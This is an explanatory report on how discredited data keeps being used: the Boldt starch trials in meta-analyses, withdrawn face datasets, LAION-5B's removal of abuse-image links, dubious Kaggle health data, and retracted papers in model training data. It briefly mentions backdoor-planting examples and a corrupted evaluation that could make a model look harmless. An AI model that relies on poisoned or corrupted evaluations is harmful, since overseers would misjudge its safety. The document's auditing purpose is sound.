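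Across all the trials, the ratio of the death rates was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.14), according to HealthDay. A ratio of 1.00 means no difference, so the data barely ruled that out. Removing Boldt's 590 patients, about 5% of the total, strengthened the evidence of harm. The increase in kidney failure was also significant without his trials (Healio, 2013).

The arithmetic shows how so few patients can shift an average. Meta-analyses of this kind average the logarithms of the ratios. If the removed trials carry a share *w* of the total weight and their average logarithm is *d*, the new average is

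(old average − *w* × *d*) / (1 − *w*)

Suppose, for illustration, that Boldt's trials had 5% of the weight and an average ratio of 0.80, meaning fewer deaths with starch. The logarithm of 1.07 is 0.068 and that of 0.80 is −0.223, so the average without those trials is (0.068 + 0.011) / 0.95, or 0.083, which gives a ratio of about 1.09. A shift this small was enough to change how doctors should read the evidence because the original interval already touched 1.00.

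The seven trials had not been retracted at the time. According to MDedge, Boldt had published them before 1999, the cutoff date for the misconduct investigation. The reviewers removed them because Boldt had run them, without proof that any were false. A search limited to retracted papers would have left them in, which is another reason to re-check everything from a distrusted source.

The same group had included seven of Boldt's studies in an earlier review, *Renal outcomes and mortality following hydroxyethyl starch resuscitation of critically ill patients*. The journal added a warning to its title, urging readers to interpret the review with "extreme caution" until the new analysis was ready. Anyone who found the review in a database would see the warning before the conclusion.

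Leaving out Boldt's trials didn't make the remaining ones reliable. Zarychanski and colleagues rated most of the 38 trials at unclear or high risk of bias. They still considered the evidence strong enough to advise against using starch for this purpose, according to the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination's *Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good*.

### Face datasets that stayed in use

Dataset owners often withdraw data because of privacy or consent concerns, and the data may still be accurate. Studies of withdrawn datasets therefore provide little evidence about how many conclusions drawn from the data are wrong, but they show whether a withdrawal stops people from using it.

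*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined two datasets whose creators withdrew them in 2019 after criticism. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, and DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus.

The researchers first listed each dataset's derivatives, such as cleaned or cropped copies, versions with new labels, and models trained on the images. They collected papers that cited the original or a derivative, then read about a fifth of them to see which had used the data.

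| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers read | 276 | 275 |
| Papers read that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses found in papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

If the samples were representative, there were about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in 2020. More than half of the sampled papers citing DukeMTMC or its derivatives hadn't used the data, so citation counts alone would have overstated its use. But the researchers kept finding derivatives that weren't on their list, so they treat their counts as minimums. Some of the 2020 papers may have relied on work that began before the withdrawal.

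Derivatives accounted for much of the continued use. The researchers could no longer find the original DukeMTMC, but its images were still available in two derived datasets. MS-Celeb-1M was still available in full from two archives, and 20 GitHub repositories offered models trained on it. Microsoft had told a journalist that it removed the dataset because "the research challenge is over", which gave users no reason to stop using it.

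Later evidence on MS-Celeb-1M seems mixed. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using it in December 2022. The search relied on the dataset's name, so it could easily have missed projects using a derivative with another name. *How Private is Private?* (2026) includes one such derivative, MS1MV2, among its sources, more than seven years after MS-Celeb-1M's withdrawal.

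Some researchers knowingly keep using withdrawn data because they need to compare their results with older ones. *FunFace* (2026), which proposes a method for training face-recognition systems, notes that MS-Celeb-1M has been withdrawn but still reports results on data derived from it "to enable fair comparison with prior work". A developer may be tempted to keep a tainted evaluation because all its older models have scores on it. If the developer still has those models, rerunning them on a replacement evaluation would remove that reason.

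### Cleaning LAION-5B

LAION-5B shows that cleaning a dataset, even fairly thoroughly, does not change the models already trained on it. The non-profit LAION had published the dataset as 5.8 billion links to online images, each with a text description. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset and asked users to delete or clean their copies.

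LAION (2024) describes how it removed links to abuse images without anyone opening them. In early 2023 it had stored a hash of every image as a defence against data poisoning. Child-protection organisations later supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images. LAION compared these with its stored hashes and links and found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 from Stanford. It deleted them, along with about 65 million other entries that an automated filter and a keyword search had marked as suspicious. It released the cleaned dataset in August 2024.

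Owners of old copies can compare them with the new version and delete any entries missing from it. The two versions differ by tens of millions of entries, so the comparison doesn't reveal which few links led to illegal images. A developer could use the same approach when a list of corrupted items would itself be dangerous, as with examples that plant a backdoor.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit, but this applies only to images its partners already knew about. Exact hashes miss new images and slightly altered copies. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reports that Thiel's search had also used looser matching and classifiers, which found many new candidates that outside parties then verified. LAION's broad filter may have removed other such images, but nobody knows how many remained.

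Thiel praised the cleaned dataset and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" trained on the old one, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford researchers had singled out as popular for making explicit images, stayed easily available for eight months. Runway ML removed it that same week.

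The risk was much smaller for some other models. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) traces the lineage of PLIP, a model for medical images whose developers trained it partly on 32,000 images from LAION-5B without filtering them rigorously. PLIP is tainted in the sense used here, but a random sample of that size would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 2,236 links. An auditor could find out whether PLIP's sample did by checking the 32,000 images against the hash lists, which would take far less work than retraining the model.

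### Warnings that never reach users

*Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two health datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from the data-sharing website Kaggle. Neither came with any account of when, where or how the data were collected, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the data were real. They found 125 studies that had used the datasets to build models for predicting illness. Three of the models showed evidence of use in clinical practice, and a patent for a medical device cited another.

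Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, also complained to Kaggle about a set of photographs that supposedly showed stroke patients but included celebrities and people with a different condition. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that Kaggle removed the set only months later, after a journal complained that it included the journal's copyrighted pictures. The dataset's page now shows an error message with no explanation, so researchers who had already downloaded the photographs would not learn about their quality from it.

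The other stroke dataset is still online. In July 2026, a preprint defended its use of the dataset by calling it "widely adopted" and pointing out that more than 100 articles had used it. The preprint took that figure from Barnett's work, which counted the articles to show how far the unreliable data had spread.

Retracted papers also end up in the data used to train language models. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers, and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. In a sample of these, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

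Gracia also tested whether models can recognise a correction, using 59 passages of European Union law. Shown the original and corrected versions side by side, five models chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version was dated and labelled as the original or the correction, they chose the corrected one 93% of the time. This supports attaching a warning to every copy of a bad artefact, although the labels were in the prompt and might work less well in training data.

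These results need confirmation because Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools, a single AI model did most of the reading and judging, and several of the study's quality checks failed. The study also found no sign that a model trained on uncorrected legal texts preferred the errors more than its base model did. Finding a bad document in the training data therefore doesn't establish that a model's answers depend on it.

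### What citations can't show

Citation searches can show how widely people used a piece of work and whether they kept using it after its withdrawal. They usually miss unpublished use, such as a company training a product on an old copy of a dataset. Indirect use is also easy to miss. For example, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes a model that LAION used to pick attractive images for one of its datasets. Companies have also used this model to select their own training images, and researchers to score image generators. A fault in the model could therefore affect work that contains no LAION data.

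A citation doesn't always mean reliance, since people also cite bad work to criticise it. Citation totals can mislead too, because one paper can account for a large share of them. Gracia found that 212 of 397 retracted papers still received citations at least a year after retraction, but one paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations.

An AI developer should be able to do better than this inside the company, because it can log who opened a dataset and which training runs used it. But the logs would still miss choices that nobody recorded.

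Leave-out analysis can't recover those choices, because it removes only the bad input. If researchers thought a question was settled because of a false trial, they may never have run the trial that would have contradicted it, and recalculating the meta-analysis doesn't supply that missing trial. If a corrupted evaluation made a model look harmless and staff cancelled further tests, the safety report's conclusions might still seem supported without that evaluation only because nobody collected the evidence against them. An auditor should therefore ask what people decided not to do during the exposure window, as well as what they produced.

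### Why it costs more to remove data from a model

A meta-analysis lists each trial's result and weight separately, so anyone with the data can remove a trial and repeat the calculation in seconds. Most of the work in VITALITY was finding the reviews and copying out their data, for which Xu and colleagues trained 60 student volunteers.

A developer cannot delete a single record from a trained model, because training mixes all the inputs together. They have to retrain the model or rely on unlearning.

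The result of retraining is also harder to interpret than that of rerunning a meta-analysis. A meta-analysis gives the same answer if the trials and method stay the same, so when one trial is left out, any change comes from its removal. But two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently by chance. If a developer retrains once without a suspect supplier's data and the model misbehaves less, the improvement may be due to chance. The developer would need several runs with the data and several without. Testing 20 suppliers one at a time, with three runs excluding each supplier's data and three using all the data, would take 63 training runs.

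Leave-out analysis takes much less work when the tainted items are grades or test results that nobody has used for training. If the developer kept the individual results as well as the average, it can remove the tainted ones and recalculate the score almost as easily as a medical reviewer can remove a trial from a review.
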